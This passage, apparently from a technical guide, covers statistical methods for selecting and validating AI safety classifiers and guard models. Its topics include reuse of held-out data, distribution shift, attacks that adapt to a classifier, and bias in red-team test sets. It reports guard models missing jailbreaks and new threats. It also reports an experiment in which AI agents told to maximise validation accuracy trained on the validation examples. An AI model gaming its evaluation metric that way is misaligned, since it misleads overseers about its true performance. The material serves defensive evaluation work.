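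The same thing can happen by accident. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 features, none related to the label. The analyst kept features whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both datasets, then classified examples by a vote of the 500 strongest. This classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data, though its true accuracy was 50%. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation and the bootstrap would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to pick the features and test the result.

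### Thresholdout

One remedy is to put a procedure between the team and the held-out data that reveals as little as possible. An earlier paper by the same group, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), began this line of work. The version in the 2015 paper, *Thresholdout*, works as follows:

1. The team submits a candidate.
2. Thresholdout computes the candidate's average loss on the training set and on the held-out set.
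3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus some random noise, it returns the training score, which the team already knew.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget $B$.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

A candidate that does equally well on both datasets therefore reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. The noise makes the answers *differentially private*, which means replacing any one held-out conversation would barely change the probability of any sequence of answers. Later candidates therefore depend only weakly on any one of these conversations, so they cannot fit the held-out set closely.

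For $m$ candidates, a tolerance $\tau$ and a failure probability $\beta$, the required number of held-out examples is of order

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\,\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\ln\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\right\}.$$

The required size of the held-out set again grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, but it grows much faster with the number of overfitted ones. The constants are also so large that, for 200 candidates, a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.5 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues do not intend these constants for direct use. In their simulation they added far less noise than the proof requires, and Thresholdout still kept the analyst from overfitting. When they made 20 of the features weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

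Step 3 would cause a practical problem for a safety team. A probe can easily reach 100% accuracy on its training data and 95% on new data, so the gap would exceed the threshold for almost every probe and the budget would run out. The theorem does not require the comparison score to come from the training set. A separate development set would work better, because a candidate that isn't overfit to either set should score about the same on both.

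### The Ladder

Someone who only wants to know the best result so far needs even less information. Blum and Hardt designed the *Ladder* for this case. It keeps a record of the lowest loss. If a new candidate beats the record by more than a step $\eta$, the Ladder publishes the new loss, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old record.

The proof counts transcripts, meaning the possible sequences of published answers. A loss that starts at 1 or below can fall by $\eta$ at most about $1/\eta$ times, so a transcript consists of a few improvements and long stretches of repetition. If the team's method for designing candidates is fixed, each transcript leads to one particular next candidate. The number of candidates that could ever arise is then at most about

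$$\left(\frac{4k}{\eta}\right)^{1/\eta+2}$$

for $k$ submissions. Each of them, taken by itself, does not depend on the held-out data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to all of them and the usual sum over candidates goes through. With the best choice of $\eta$, the error in the published record is of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. No method can do better than order $(\log k/n)^{1/2}$, even for candidates fixed in advance.

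With 200 submissions and 2,000 conversations, the Ladder's guarantee is only about 27 points at 95% confidence, but the method does much better in practice. Blum and Hardt tested a version with no step size to choose, where a candidate must beat the record holder by one standard error of the difference between them. When they ran the voting attack with 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard's scores became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from the best of that many random guessers. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

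The guarantee assumes that each competitor has a separate record and that competitors share no information. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), if one participant has $M$ accounts, the number of examples required for an error of $\epsilon$ rises to order $M/\epsilon^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Several groups in one company that share a held-out set and talk to each other are in the same position as a participant with several accounts.

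### One-bit feedback

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, go further and withhold the score altogether. The team learns only whether its latest candidate beat the best one so far. This makes the transcripts easy to count. The first candidate always counts as an improvement, so with $T$ submissions there are at most

$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

possible positions for the first $j$ improvements. If the team fixes the number of submissions, the maximum number of improvements and the failure probabilities $\delta_j$ in advance, the score of every record holder is within

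$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

of its true value, with a probability of at least one minus the sum of the $\delta_j$.

With $n = 5{,}000$, 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.4 points for the first record holder ($N_1 = 1$) and 4.7 points for the seventh ($N_7$ is about 14 million). If the team had fixed all 50 candidates in advance, the margin would have been 2.8 points, so adapting widens it by at most about 2 points. If the team saw exact scores, the same counting argument would give a margin of roughly 20 points.

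These margins are for an overall error rate. With 2,000 conversations, the margin for the seventh record holder is 7.4 points. For miss rates measured on 100 harmful conversations, the margin is 33 points, which is too wide to be useful.

Bertran and colleagues tested whether one-bit feedback slows progress, using AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus. The agents wrote and revised training code for eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and reward modelling. On all eight, the final models developed with one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed those developed with numerical scores on separate test data. On the five classification tasks, a sharper version of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the gaps between validation and test accuracy were at most 1.9 points.

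### Allocating the error over decision histories

Even with one-bit feedback, a candidate can take the lead by luck. A team that replaces its deployed classifier whenever a new one looks better may want a guarantee that each replacement is a real improvement. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called REUSE, designed for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that raise a benchmark score.

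In each round, a proposer submits up to $K$ modified versions of the current system. REUSE compares each with the current system on the same $n$ evaluation examples and reports to the proposer only which version it promoted, if any. A *false promotion* installs a version that is no better than the one it replaces. The winner's curse can cause a false promotion within a single round. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Yang Xu et al., 2026) addresses this problem for adaptive benchmarking. Testing over many rounds adds more chances for error, and the standard proof fails because later proposals depend on earlier results.

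The test uses only the examples on which exactly one of the two systems is right. If the new version is no better, it is right on each of these with probability at most one half. If it is right on $n_+$ of $M$ such examples, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin comes up heads at least $n_+$ times in $M$ tosses.

To decide how small the p-value must be, REUSE counts the decision histories that could have led to the comparison. If there have been $p$ promotions before round $t$, they could have happened in $\binom{t-1}{p}$ different sets of rounds, and each could have gone to any of $K$ versions. Each comparison therefore gets an error allowance of

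$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}.$$

The allowances sum to at most $\alpha$ over all rounds, histories and versions. With $\alpha = 5\%$, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a true improvement, however the proposer uses earlier decisions. By default, half of each allowance goes to the test and half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement.

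The requirement becomes very strict as the run goes on. Suppose the two systems disagree on 100 examples.

| Comparison | Allowance for the test | Wins needed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A single test at 5% | $0.05$ | 59 |
| REUSE, first round, 8 proposals | $8 \times 10^{-4}$ | 67 |
| REUSE, round 100 after three promotions, 8 proposals a round | $2 \times 10^{-16}$ | 89 |
| REUSE, fourth test after two promotions, one proposal per test | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 71 |

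The last row shows how to avoid most of the penalty for reuse. The proposer can screen its versions on separate development data and submit only the most promising one. $K$ is then 1, and $t$ counts only the rounds in which a version reaches the evaluation set.

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with other promotion rules on the task of predicting forest cover type from 54 tabular features, such as elevation and soil type. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes to the classifier's settings in each of 200 rounds. The researchers repeated this with 30 seeds and checked every promotion on 50,000 separate examples. The table shows the results with 2,000 evaluation examples.

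| Promotion rule | Promotions in 30 runs | False promotions | Final gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain on the evaluation set | 390 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Statistical test at 5% for each proposal | 193 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Same test at 5% divided by 1,600 | 38 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 |

With 10,000 evaluation examples, picking the largest gain still made 71 false promotions, while REUSE made none. Both gained 7.19 points. A larger evaluation set reduces noise, but it also lets smaller differences decide a promotion, including spurious ones.

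False promotions were common in this task but did little damage. The simplest rule made 75 of them and still ended with as good a classifier as REUSE. Its evaluation set overstated the final gain by only 0.43 points, compared with 10 points for the majority vote. The simple rule was enough for a team that only wants a good final classifier, but REUSE matters more to one that deploys every promoted version or has to justify each change.

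The comparison also favours REUSE because it screened its proposals on a development set of 20,000 examples, ten times the size of the smaller evaluation set. The other rules also showed the proposer development scores but did not use them to screen proposals. Because of the screening, few of REUSE's proposals reached the evaluation set. In a later batch of ten runs with the same settings, it used the evaluation set about four times per run. A variant of REUSE that tested a version on the evaluation set in every round made only one promotion per run with 2,000 evaluation examples, about as few as the test at 5% divided by 1,600. Much of REUSE's success therefore probably comes from the screening.

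The final test still matters when the screening is weak. Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples, relaxed the criterion for submission and used 10,000 evaluation examples. Over ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine submissions that were not real improvements and promoted 47 that were. Without the test, the same procedure made six false promotions.

### New data for each candidate

A team can also avoid reuse instead of controlling it. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) proposes freezing each candidate before drawing a fresh sample to test it on. Hoeffding's inequality then applies again, because the candidate cannot depend on data drawn after it was frozen. If the team uses the result to change the candidate, the changed version needs another fresh sample. The framework also checks the evaluator against a more trusted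 procedure, using new examples for each candidate, because a change in a system's style can change how accurately an automated grader scores it. Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation but not on a real agent.

Harmless traffic is plentiful enough to test each candidate on a fresh sample, but a fixed supply of labelled data has to be divided among the candidates. Splitting 5,000 conversations into 50 samples of 100 would give each candidate a margin of error of about 19 points, compared with at most 4.7 for one-bit feedback on the full set. Fresh samples make more sense if only a few candidates reach a final test.

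### How much ordinary reuse has hurt

The evidence on reusing public benchmarks is mostly reassuring, although worst-case theory suggests that years of reuse should have made them useless. Bertran and colleagues describe two studies from 2019. Benjamin Recht and co-workers collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two long-reused image benchmarks. Accuracy was clearly lower on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones. This suggests that the new images were different or harder, and that adaptive overfitting was not the main cause of the drop. Rebecca Roelofs and co-workers compared public and final scores in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting.

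One possible explanation is that real models make many of the same mistakes, as Mania and colleagues found, so picking the best of them benefits less from chance than picking the best of 200 coin-tossers. Blum and Hardt suggest another: researchers who use a test set only to check whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are in effect following the Ladder algorithm.

Bertran and colleagues offer a third explanation, that successful training recipes are short. In their experiments with numerical scores, one agent searched for a good model, another summarised its strategy in at most 32 tokens (word fragments), and a third tried to rebuild the model from only that summary and the training data. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, the rebuilt model's validation performance was within 5% of the original's or better. A summary this short cannot carry much information about a validation set's peculiarities.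 The original agents also showed no overfitting on any of the eight tasks, although some ran for several hundred iterations.

The results were different when the researchers told agents to maximise validation accuracy by any means and gave them the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate test data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. For some tasks, the researchers had also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels to reward memorisation. The figure therefore reflects deliberate optimisation with full access to the validation set, and is weak evidence of how often ordinary development produces such gaps.

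In the same experiment, a fresh agent tried to rebuild the model at each checkpoint from a 128-token summary. It failed at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at only 6 of the other 64. A safety team can run a similar check by asking a colleague who has never seen the held-out data to rebuild the winning classifier from a short description. If the copy scores much worse, the original may have overfitted to the held-out set.

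The closest evidence for safety classifiers is that AlphaEvolve's gains were smaller on the Gemini test data. This evidence is ambiguous because the test data also came from a different distribution.

### Reading individual misses

Most of the reassuring evidence comes from leaderboards that report a single score. Safety teams usually look at more detailed results, such as the miss rate for each type of attack or the false alarm rate for each group of users. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) examines how much this extra detail reduces a benchmark's reusability.

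Candidates only occasionally lower the overall record, but when there are several criteria, many more candidates can set a record for some weighting of them, and each such record reveals something about the held-out data. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of examples needed to track the best score still grows only with $\log k$ for $k$ submissions. But once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of $\log k$, the number of examples needed grows like $\sqrt k$ in the worst case, as it does for answering arbitrary adaptive questions. This holds even if the evaluator reveals only which candidate is best under a given weighting.

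Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real benchmarks for language models, each with five to ten tasks. They built thousands of "routers" that send each question to one of two models at random, observed the feedback, and combined promising routers by majority vote. When the feedback was a single overall score, released only for new records, the combined router ranked first on the reused questions in 48.5% of trials on average. When the feedback included scores for each task, released only for routers that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task, the combined router ranked first on those questions in 95.2% of trials. It never ranked first on the held-out questions.

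Requiring a minimum improvement before releasing feedback helped. With a half-point margin on one of the benchmarks, the rate was 66.8% when the feedback gave task scores and 8.4% when it gave a single score. These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem.

A team learns far more from results for individual conversations than from scores for each task. In the example of random guessers, a team that sees which of one guesser's answers were wrong can flip them. After just one submission, it then has a classifier with 100% measured accuracy but 50% true accuracy.

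In a more realistic case, a prompted classifier misses 10 of the 100 harmful conversations. An engineer reads the ten and adds a line to the detection prompt for each, and the measured miss rate falls to zero. If the new lines describe general patterns, the classifier has improved, but if they match only those ten wordings, its true miss rate is still about 10%. The held-out score is the same in both cases. There are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ ways to choose which 10 of 100 conversations a classifier misses, so learning which ones it missed can give the engineer as much information as 44 yes-or-no answers. A full run of one-bit feedback, with 50 submissions and seven improvements, gives about 24 answers' worth.

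Engineers cannot improve a classifier without reading its mistakes, so they need data set aside for that purpose. A workable arrangement has three sets:

- a development set, whose individual results engineers may read as often as they like;
- a selection set, which only an automated script can access and which returns one bit or a promotion decision for each submission;
- a reporting set, which the team uses once, for the classifier it has decided to deploy.

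If someone reads conversations from the selection set, the team should move them to the development set and replace them with new ones. The team should also move every other conversation from the same attack family, because an engineer who has read one wording of an attack has in effect seen the others. Conversations that red-teamers wrote to defeat one particular candidate also belong in the development set, since they make that candidate look worse than the others.

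## Harmful inputs that shift or are aimed at the classifier

A team can keep its reporting set clean, use it only once, and still misjudge the classifier it deploys, because users and attackers may send inputs unlike those in the set. This *distribution shift* breaks the condition that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the reporting set. Attackers who study the classifier cause a further problem, because their inputs depend on which candidate the team chose.

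### What remains of the regret bound

Write $R$ for risk on the held-out distribution, $R'$ for risk in use, and $k'$ for the candidate with the lowest risk in use. The regret in use splits into three parts:

$$\begin{aligned} R'(\psi_{\hat k}) - R'(\psi_{k'}) = {} & \big[R'(\psi_{\hat k}) - R(\psi_{\hat k})\big] + \big[R(\psi_{\hat k}) - R(\psi_{k'})\big] \\ & + \big[R(\psi_{k'}) - R'(\psi_{k'})\big]. \end{aligned}$$

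The middle bracket is at most the regret on the held-out distribution, because $k'$ cannot beat the oracle there. Each outer bracket is at most the largest change in any candidate's risk, so

$$\text{regret in use} \le \text{regret on the held-out distribution} + 2\max_k \big|R'(\psi_k) - R(\psi_k)\big|.$$

More held-out data shrinks only the first term. Suppose candidate A misses 5% of short attacks and 40% of long ones, while B misses 8% and 10%. If 5% of the held-out attacks are long, A misses 6.75% of them overall and B misses 8.1%, so A is the better choice. If half the attacks after deployment are long, A misses 22.5% and B only 9%. The ranking reverses once long attacks exceed about 9% of the total.

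Extra data from the held-out distribution makes this worse. With 100 harmful conversations, the team picks B about a third of the time because of noise, and the expected regret in use is 8.7 percentage points. With 10,000, the team picks A almost every time, and the regret rises to 13.5 points.

The bound here is 31.5 points, twice the 15.75-point rise in A's miss rate. It is loose because the two outer brackets sum to the change in the winner's risk minus the change in the risk of $k'$. If every candidate gets worse by the same amount, the team loses nothing by its choice, although its published error rate is wrong. The robot-hazard detectors of Shan and colleagues came close to this case: all seven did worse on new tasks but kept their order.

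Which of two real classifiers misses fewer attacks also depends on the mix of attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares the guard model LlamaGuard with a linear probe at similar false alarm rates (3.0% and 3.7%). LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, while the probe caught 64.7% of plainly harmful requests and 59.5% of jailbreaks. If these are the only two kinds of attack, LlamaGuard misses fewer when plainly harmful requests make up more than about 48% of attacks, and the probe misses fewer below that share.

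### Guard models on new prompts

The largest published drop in accuracy comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which tested ten public guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

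Accuracy exaggerates some of these drops, because 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, compared with 800 of the 1,300 public ones. A guard that lets nearly everything through therefore loses accuracy on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts. The last two columns of the table give that share, calculated from the published totals. They are ranges because each guard could have classified anywhere from none to all ten of the new harmless prompts correctly.

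| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard-8B did get much worse, but LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about as many harmful prompts as before, and its 26-point drop comes mostly from the change in composition.

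A team that chose a guard by its score on the public prompts would have picked Qwen3Guard-8B, which scored 17 points below the best guard, LlamaGuard-3-1B, on the new prompts. That doesn't make LlamaGuard-3-1B a good choice, because false alarms barely lower a guard's score on the new prompts. A guard that flagged everything would score 93% on them. Over the whole test, LlamaGuard-3-1B flagged 36% of harmless prompts, against 9% for Qwen3Guard-8B.

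The study is also limited because Young wrote the new prompts and may have favoured styles likely to succeed. Accuracy on 145 prompts has a margin of error of about 8 points. The paper lists sources for 610 harmless prompts but counts 510 in its totals. Young suspects some guards were trained on the public prompts but says the data cannot prove it. The new prompts were less openly harmful than the public ones, which alone could explain much of the drop in accuracy.

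*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) measures how a known leak of test prompts affected one guard model's score. The model caught 80.6% of attacks across the benchmark S-Eval and 99.6% in a contaminated category. Excluding that category lowered the overall figure to 78.4%. The category made up only about a tenth of the benchmark, so the effect could still be large where most of the test prompts have leaked.

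*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test of guard models. Some of the team work at the security company Sangfor, and the data came from its deployed guard model. They collected six new kinds of threat from customer traffic between April and June 2026. Three were new ways of disguising a request, and three were new kinds of harmful content. They tested eight public guards on these threats and on six older benchmarks, using the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful inputs caught. The table shows the largest guard from each family, with its average F1 on the six new threats and on the six older benchmarks.

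| Guard model | Six public benchmarks | Six new threats | Misinformation about physical harm (one of the six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.6 | 66.2 | 55.4 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 73.2 | 46.1 | 66.7 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 70.2 | 32.0 | 63.8 |

All eight guards did worse on the new threats. The four in the table kept their order, and YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best average of all eight on both types of test. Among all eight, the smaller YuFeng-XGuard-0.6B fell from second place to fourth. The four large guards also changed places on individual threats, and Qwen3Guard-8B fell below both LlamaGuard-3-8B and ShieldGemma-9B on misinformation about physical harm. Public benchmarks may therefore be a fair guide to which guard does best on average across many new threats, but a poor guide to which does best on a particular threat.

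### Probes on datasets left out of training

Probes lose accuracy on unfamiliar data too. Fomin assembled 18 datasets with 105,000 harmful and harmless prompts, and compared ordinary five-fold cross-validation with a stricter version that tests on a dataset entirely excluded from training. For a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 under the ordinary version to 0.912 under the stricter one. Ordinary cross-validation did not reveal this loss. Across four base models, its AUC was always at least 0.996, while the stricter AUC ranged from 0.829 to 0.920, a drop of 8.0 to 16.5 points.

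One possible cause is that a probe can learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. After Fomin merged two related datasets, 11 of the resulting 17 were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising one of those 11 is enough to predict the label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy from the language model's internal features. But the gap was also large on datasets that mixed both classes, and removing 14 suspicious features hardly changed the AUC, so Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts explain the gap.

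The best type of probe also depended on the base model. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on raw activations correctly classified 81.8% of prompts from left-out datasets, while one on features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into many rarely active parts) correctly classified 74.5%. On Gemma-3-27B, the probe on sparse autoencoder features did better, with 76.2% correct compared with 68.3% for the probe on raw activations.

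A team can extend the idea of grouped folds by leaving out whole datasets, then select candidates by the resulting score. The number of datasets then limits the score's precision. Fomin's raw-activation probe on Llama had accuracies from 43% to 99.6% on the 17 datasets. If we treat the datasets as the random sample, the standard error of the average accuracy is about 4 points, despite the 105,000 prompts. Selecting on such a score also brings back the winner's curse, and Fomin's comparison of base models used the layer with the best left-out accuracy for each model.

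### An attacker who responds to the classifier

Fomin points out that a small drop on left-out datasets does not show that a classifier can withstand people who adapt to it. Such attackers choose their inputs after deployment and keep the ones that work. The relevant quantity is then the *adversarial risk*,

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\psi) = E\Big[\max_{x' \in A(X)} L\big(1, \psi(x')\big)\Big],$$

where $X$ is a harmful request and $A(X)$ contains every input that would serve the attacker equally well. The average runs over what attackers want, but for each request the loss is the worst case over all the ways of asking.

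One candidate can have a lower average risk than another but a higher adversarial risk. Suppose candidate C misses each harmful input with a probability of 1%, independently across wordings of the same request. Candidate D always misses the same 2% of harmful requests, however the attacker words them, and always catches the rest. On a held-out set, C misses half as many harmful inputs as D. But an attacker who tries 100 wordings of a request gets past C 63% of the time and past D only 2% of the time.

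The shift bound cannot restore the guarantee, because it compares all candidates on the same deployment distribution, whereas here each candidate would face its own. The risk of any candidate could rise almost to 1. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks on the Gemini probes.

A narrower guarantee still holds if the team fixes an attack procedure and a budget in advance. A candidate incurs a loss of 1 for each request that the procedure gets past it, and 0 otherwise. This loss is bounded, and its average over independently drawn requests is an ordinary held-out risk, so the oracle inequality applies again, with $n$ equal to the number of requests. For five finalists and 100 requests, the Hoeffding bound on the expected regret is 9 percentage points. The selected candidate is nearly the best only against that procedure, and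 a stronger procedure invented later may reverse the ranking. The procedure must also start afresh for each request, because otherwise one discovery affects many results.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains when attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. Each rate estimates a probability that depends on the attackers' goals, the definition of success, the conditions of the attack, including its resources, and how the evaluator combines repeated tries. The share of requests on which at least one of many tries succeeds is a different quantity from the success rate of a single try. Attacks developed on one system and reused on another also measure something different from attacks developed directly on the target. A team comparing two classifiers needs to keep all these factors the same for both.

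### Test sets built from one classifier's misses

Red-teamers usually attack the classifier already in use, the incumbent, and save the attacks that get through. Suppose the incumbent and a rival each miss 10% of attacks, independently. If the test set contains only the incumbent's misses, the incumbent misses 100% of it and the rival misses 10%, although the two are equally good. Collecting more attacks this way makes it look more certain that the rival is better.

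A small share of such attacks is enough to make the comparison misleading. Suppose the incumbent and a rival each miss 10% of attacks, but 20 of the team's 100 harmful conversations are ones the incumbent missed and 80 come from elsewhere. The incumbent then misses about 28 of the 100 and the rival about 10. Even a rival that misses 20% of attacks would miss only about 20, so the team would replace its classifier with one that misses twice as many attacks. If red-teamers then attack the new classifier in the same way, the old one will look better again.

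Shared mistakes reduce the bias but do not remove it. When both candidates miss 10% of harmful inputs and their mistakes have a correlation of $\rho$, the rival also misses a fraction $0.1 + 0.9\rho$ of the inputs the incumbent misses. At $\rho = 0.6$, that is 64%.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this bias for language models on reading and reasoning tasks. They trained weak classifiers on one model's internal representations of the examples and dropped the examples that these classifiers got right, repeating the process with 18 models in turn. When the filter and the tested model shared a base model, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. They also examined a dataset of examples that people had written to fool a particular model. In the dataset's second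 and third rounds, the targeted model scored clearly below chance, while most others scored about at chance.

Filtering also disrupted the ranking of models unrelated to the filter. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on one full dataset, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. With scores so close together, a few examples could change the order. Human annotators also disagreed most about the labels of the remaining examples.

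Wrong labels would collect in a safety team's test set for the same reason. Suppose 20 of 1,000 red-team conversations are harmless but labelled "harmful". A good incumbent classifier lets nearly all 20 through, along with 10% of the other 980. About one in six of its apparent misses is then a labelling error, and a rival classifier gains points by flagging those harmless conversations. Someone should therefore check the label of every saved miss.

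Choosing test inputs by kind of threat is less biased than collecting only the individual inputs a guard missed. Ming and colleagues chose six threats that the deployed guard handled badly, but their test sets also included inputs from the same traffic that the guard judged correctly. The guard averaged 58.3 on these threats, still higher than six of the eight public guards.

The team can remove the bias by attacking every candidate with equal effort and comparing how many attempts succeed. With 200 candidates this is usually too much work, so the team would first use neutral data to narrow the library to a few finalists. Red-teamers learn as they work, so they should also rotate among the finalists instead of finishing with one before starting on the next.

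The alternative is to write the attacks without reference to any candidate. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, comes close. It uses a separate panel of small models to guide the difficulty of its prompts, and the models it evaluates are not used to build it. But the panel comes from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and the evaluated models include newer or larger members of all three. The results of Phang and colleagues suggest that being related to the panel could put these models at a disadvantage.

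### Reweighting the held-out data

If the team knows how the inputs in use differ from its held-out data, it can weight each held-out loss accordingly. *Importance-weighted cross-validation* relies on the identity

$$R'(\psi) = E\big[w(X)\,L(Y,\psi(X))\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of inputs in the held-out data and in use. In the example with short and long attacks, each long attack gets a weight of 10 and each short one 0.53. The weighted miss rates are 22.5% for A and 9% for B on average, so a large enough sample leads to the right choice.

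The identity requires that the same input have the same label probabilities in both settings and that every kind of input in use also occur in the held-out data. Weighting cannot make up for an attack family with no examples. Large weights also loosen the Hoeffding bound, which grows in proportion to the largest one. For 200 candidates and 2,000 conversations, a weight of 10 raises the bound from 3.6 points to 36. Large weights reduce the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, too, so 100 attacks with these weights count as only about 19.

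Teams usually have to estimate the weights. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used a common method that trains a simple model to tell old inputs from new ones and converts its predictions into weights. Leong used these weights to try to repair conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels meant to contain the true one a given share of the time. For three of four safety classifiers, the model separated old and new inputs perfectly. Every old example then received the minimum weight the software allowed, so all the weights were equal and reweighting had no effect.

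This failure is easy to overlook because it produces no error and the effective sample size, 300 out of 300, would normally look ideal. The cause was probably that the classifiers' internal representations had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, while there were only a few hundred examples. In a control on one classifier, Leong randomly split data from a single source into two groups. The model told the groups apart with 94% accuracy on its training examples, but on other examples its AUC was only 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A team can run this check before it trusts any estimated weights.

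Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions helped for one type of shift. The prediction sets, which should have contained the true label 90% of the time, did so 88.5% of the time for Llama Guard (up from 55.5%) and 89.5% for ShieldGemma (up from 69%). These gains are weak evidence for model selection because Leong's calibration examples were all harmless and the later ones all harmful, so more than the mix of inputs had changed.

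Weighting can also fail to help even when the weights are calculated correctly. Fomin tried seven standard ways of making the probes generalise, including several that reweight the training examples. They changed accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

### Selecting on the worst attack family

A team that does not know the future mix of attacks can score each candidate on every known attack family and pick the one whose worst family is least bad. Let $R_g(\psi_k)$ be the miss rate of candidate $k$ on family $g$, and let

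$$W(\psi_k) = \max_{g \le G} R_g(\psi_k).$$

The miss rate on any mixture of the $G$ families is a weighted average of the families' miss rates, so it is at most the largest of them, $W$. This holds even if attackers choose the mixture after studying the classifier. In the example, A's worst family has a miss rate of 40% and B's has 10%, so the team picks B.

The proof of the regret bound now has to control $KG$ scores instead of $K$. With $m$ independent examples in each family, the expected regret in $W$ is at most

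$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln (KG)}{2m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln G}{2m}}.$$

The second term is new. It is needed because the oracle's score, as the maximum of several noisy rates, is now higher on average than its true value. With ten families of ten conversations each, a candidate with a true miss rate of 10% in every family will average a measured miss rate of 26% on its worst family.

The smaller sample size matters far more than the extra families, which raise the logarithm only from 5.3 to 7.6 for 200 candidates and ten families.

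| Harmful conversations per family | Total for ten families | Bound on the expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 96 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 30 points |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 points |

If the families differ in size, the smallest one sets the limit, and near-copies within a family again count for less than separate examples.

If one family defeats every candidate, the candidates all have nearly the same maximum, and the team needs a second criterion to choose between them. The rule also ignores harmless inputs, so the team needs to set a separate limit on false alarms. Sangfor applies a related rule when it updates its guard. It deploys a new version only if the version has an F1 of at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

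None of this covers a family that nobody has seen yet.

### Validating in time order

Scoring candidates on data that arrived after their training data, as the batch method of Susmann and Chambaz does, comes closer to testing them on unseen families. Attackers who change their methods can void the batch method's guarantee, but the score can still be informative if future changes resemble past ones.

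Ming and colleagues' results allow such a test, because they scored every version of Sangfor's guard on all six threats. The first five updated versions had an average F1 of 98 on the threat they had just trained for, and 62 on the next new threat before training on it. The original guard averaged 55 on the same five new threats, so the updates helped a little with unfamiliar ones. The figure of 62 is probably too low as a forecast, because the company selected these threats for having got past the guard then in use.

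Labelled traffic can also favour the incumbent classifier. If reviewers label only the conversations the incumbent flags, the attacks it misses never enter the data. If the incumbent and a candidate each miss 10% of attacks, the incumbent would then appear to miss 0% and the candidate 10%. A team therefore needs to know how each labelled conversation entered its logs before using them to compare candidates.

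### Monitoring for a shift

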